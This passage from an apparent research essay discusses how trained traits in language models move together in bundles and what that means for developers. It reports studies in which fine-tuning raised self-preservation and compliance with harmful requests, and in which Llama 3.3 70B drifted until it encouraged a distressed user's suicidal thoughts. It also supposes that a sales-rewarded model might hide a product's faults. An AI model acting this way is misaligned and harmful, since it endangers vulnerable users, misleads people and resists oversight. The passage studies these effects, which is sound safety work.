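Some of the agreement among the fine-tuned models may come from their training examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the replies used to train all three models, so each could have picked up some of Claude's general character along with the intended trait. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies by three different models. Its traits shifted towards those of the model that had written the replies, clearly so for two of the three (correlations of 0.90 and 0.71). The reinforcement learning result is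 more convincing because the models wrote their own replies and still showed similar side effects. This is the best evidence available that the bundles come partly from the models and not just from the training data.

A developer could still change one trait alone despite a bundle of this strength. Suppose that pushing any of 24 traits by one unit moves each of the others by 0.27 in the same direction, and that the effects of several pushes add up. To raise honesty by one unit without changing the others, the developer would push honesty up by 1.32 and each of the other 23 traits down by 0.05. Each of the 24 traits could be trained separately in this way, even though every push moves all of them.

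Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this, and real side effects are far less uniform. But the example shows that "few dimensions" could mean two different things: that values move together when nobody tries to separate them, or that they can't be separated even when someone tries. The first may be true without the second. It helps a developer who can't measure every value and has to hope that the unmeasured ones follow the rest, but relying on it is risky because the developer wouldn't notice if one of them didn't.

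### What else a bundle may carry

A bundle can contain traits that nobody wants. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as a mixture of many character types and warn that, without care, it could carry "unwanted associations". Training for cooperation had side effects, and so did other fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and fine-tuning on a taste for risk raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65. Hunter and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume harmless fine-tuning leaves harmful traits unchanged, and should repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning.

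The right character may also be missing from human writing, which is full of kind doctors and honest friends but has few convincing portraits of someone who held enormous power for decades and used it well. If the nearest available character is a good person who has never had such power, getting the bundle of values right on today's questions doesn't determine what the bundle includes for situations that training never covered.

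Training a model to play the Assistant also doesn't guarantee that it will stay in character. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from this character during some conversations, especially when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask the model to reflect on its own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

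Finally, the bundles could depend on how a model is trained. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had noticeably different side effects on the same traits, which Hunter and colleagues say the account by Marks and colleagues doesn't explain. Their reinforcement learning was also brief, with at most 15 steps of 80 replies each. Commercial training runs are much longer and reward success at tasks as well as good conduct. A model rewarded for closing sales, for example, might learn to be warm while hiding the product's faults. That would separate a kind manner from honesty, which go together in most of the characters the model learned from.
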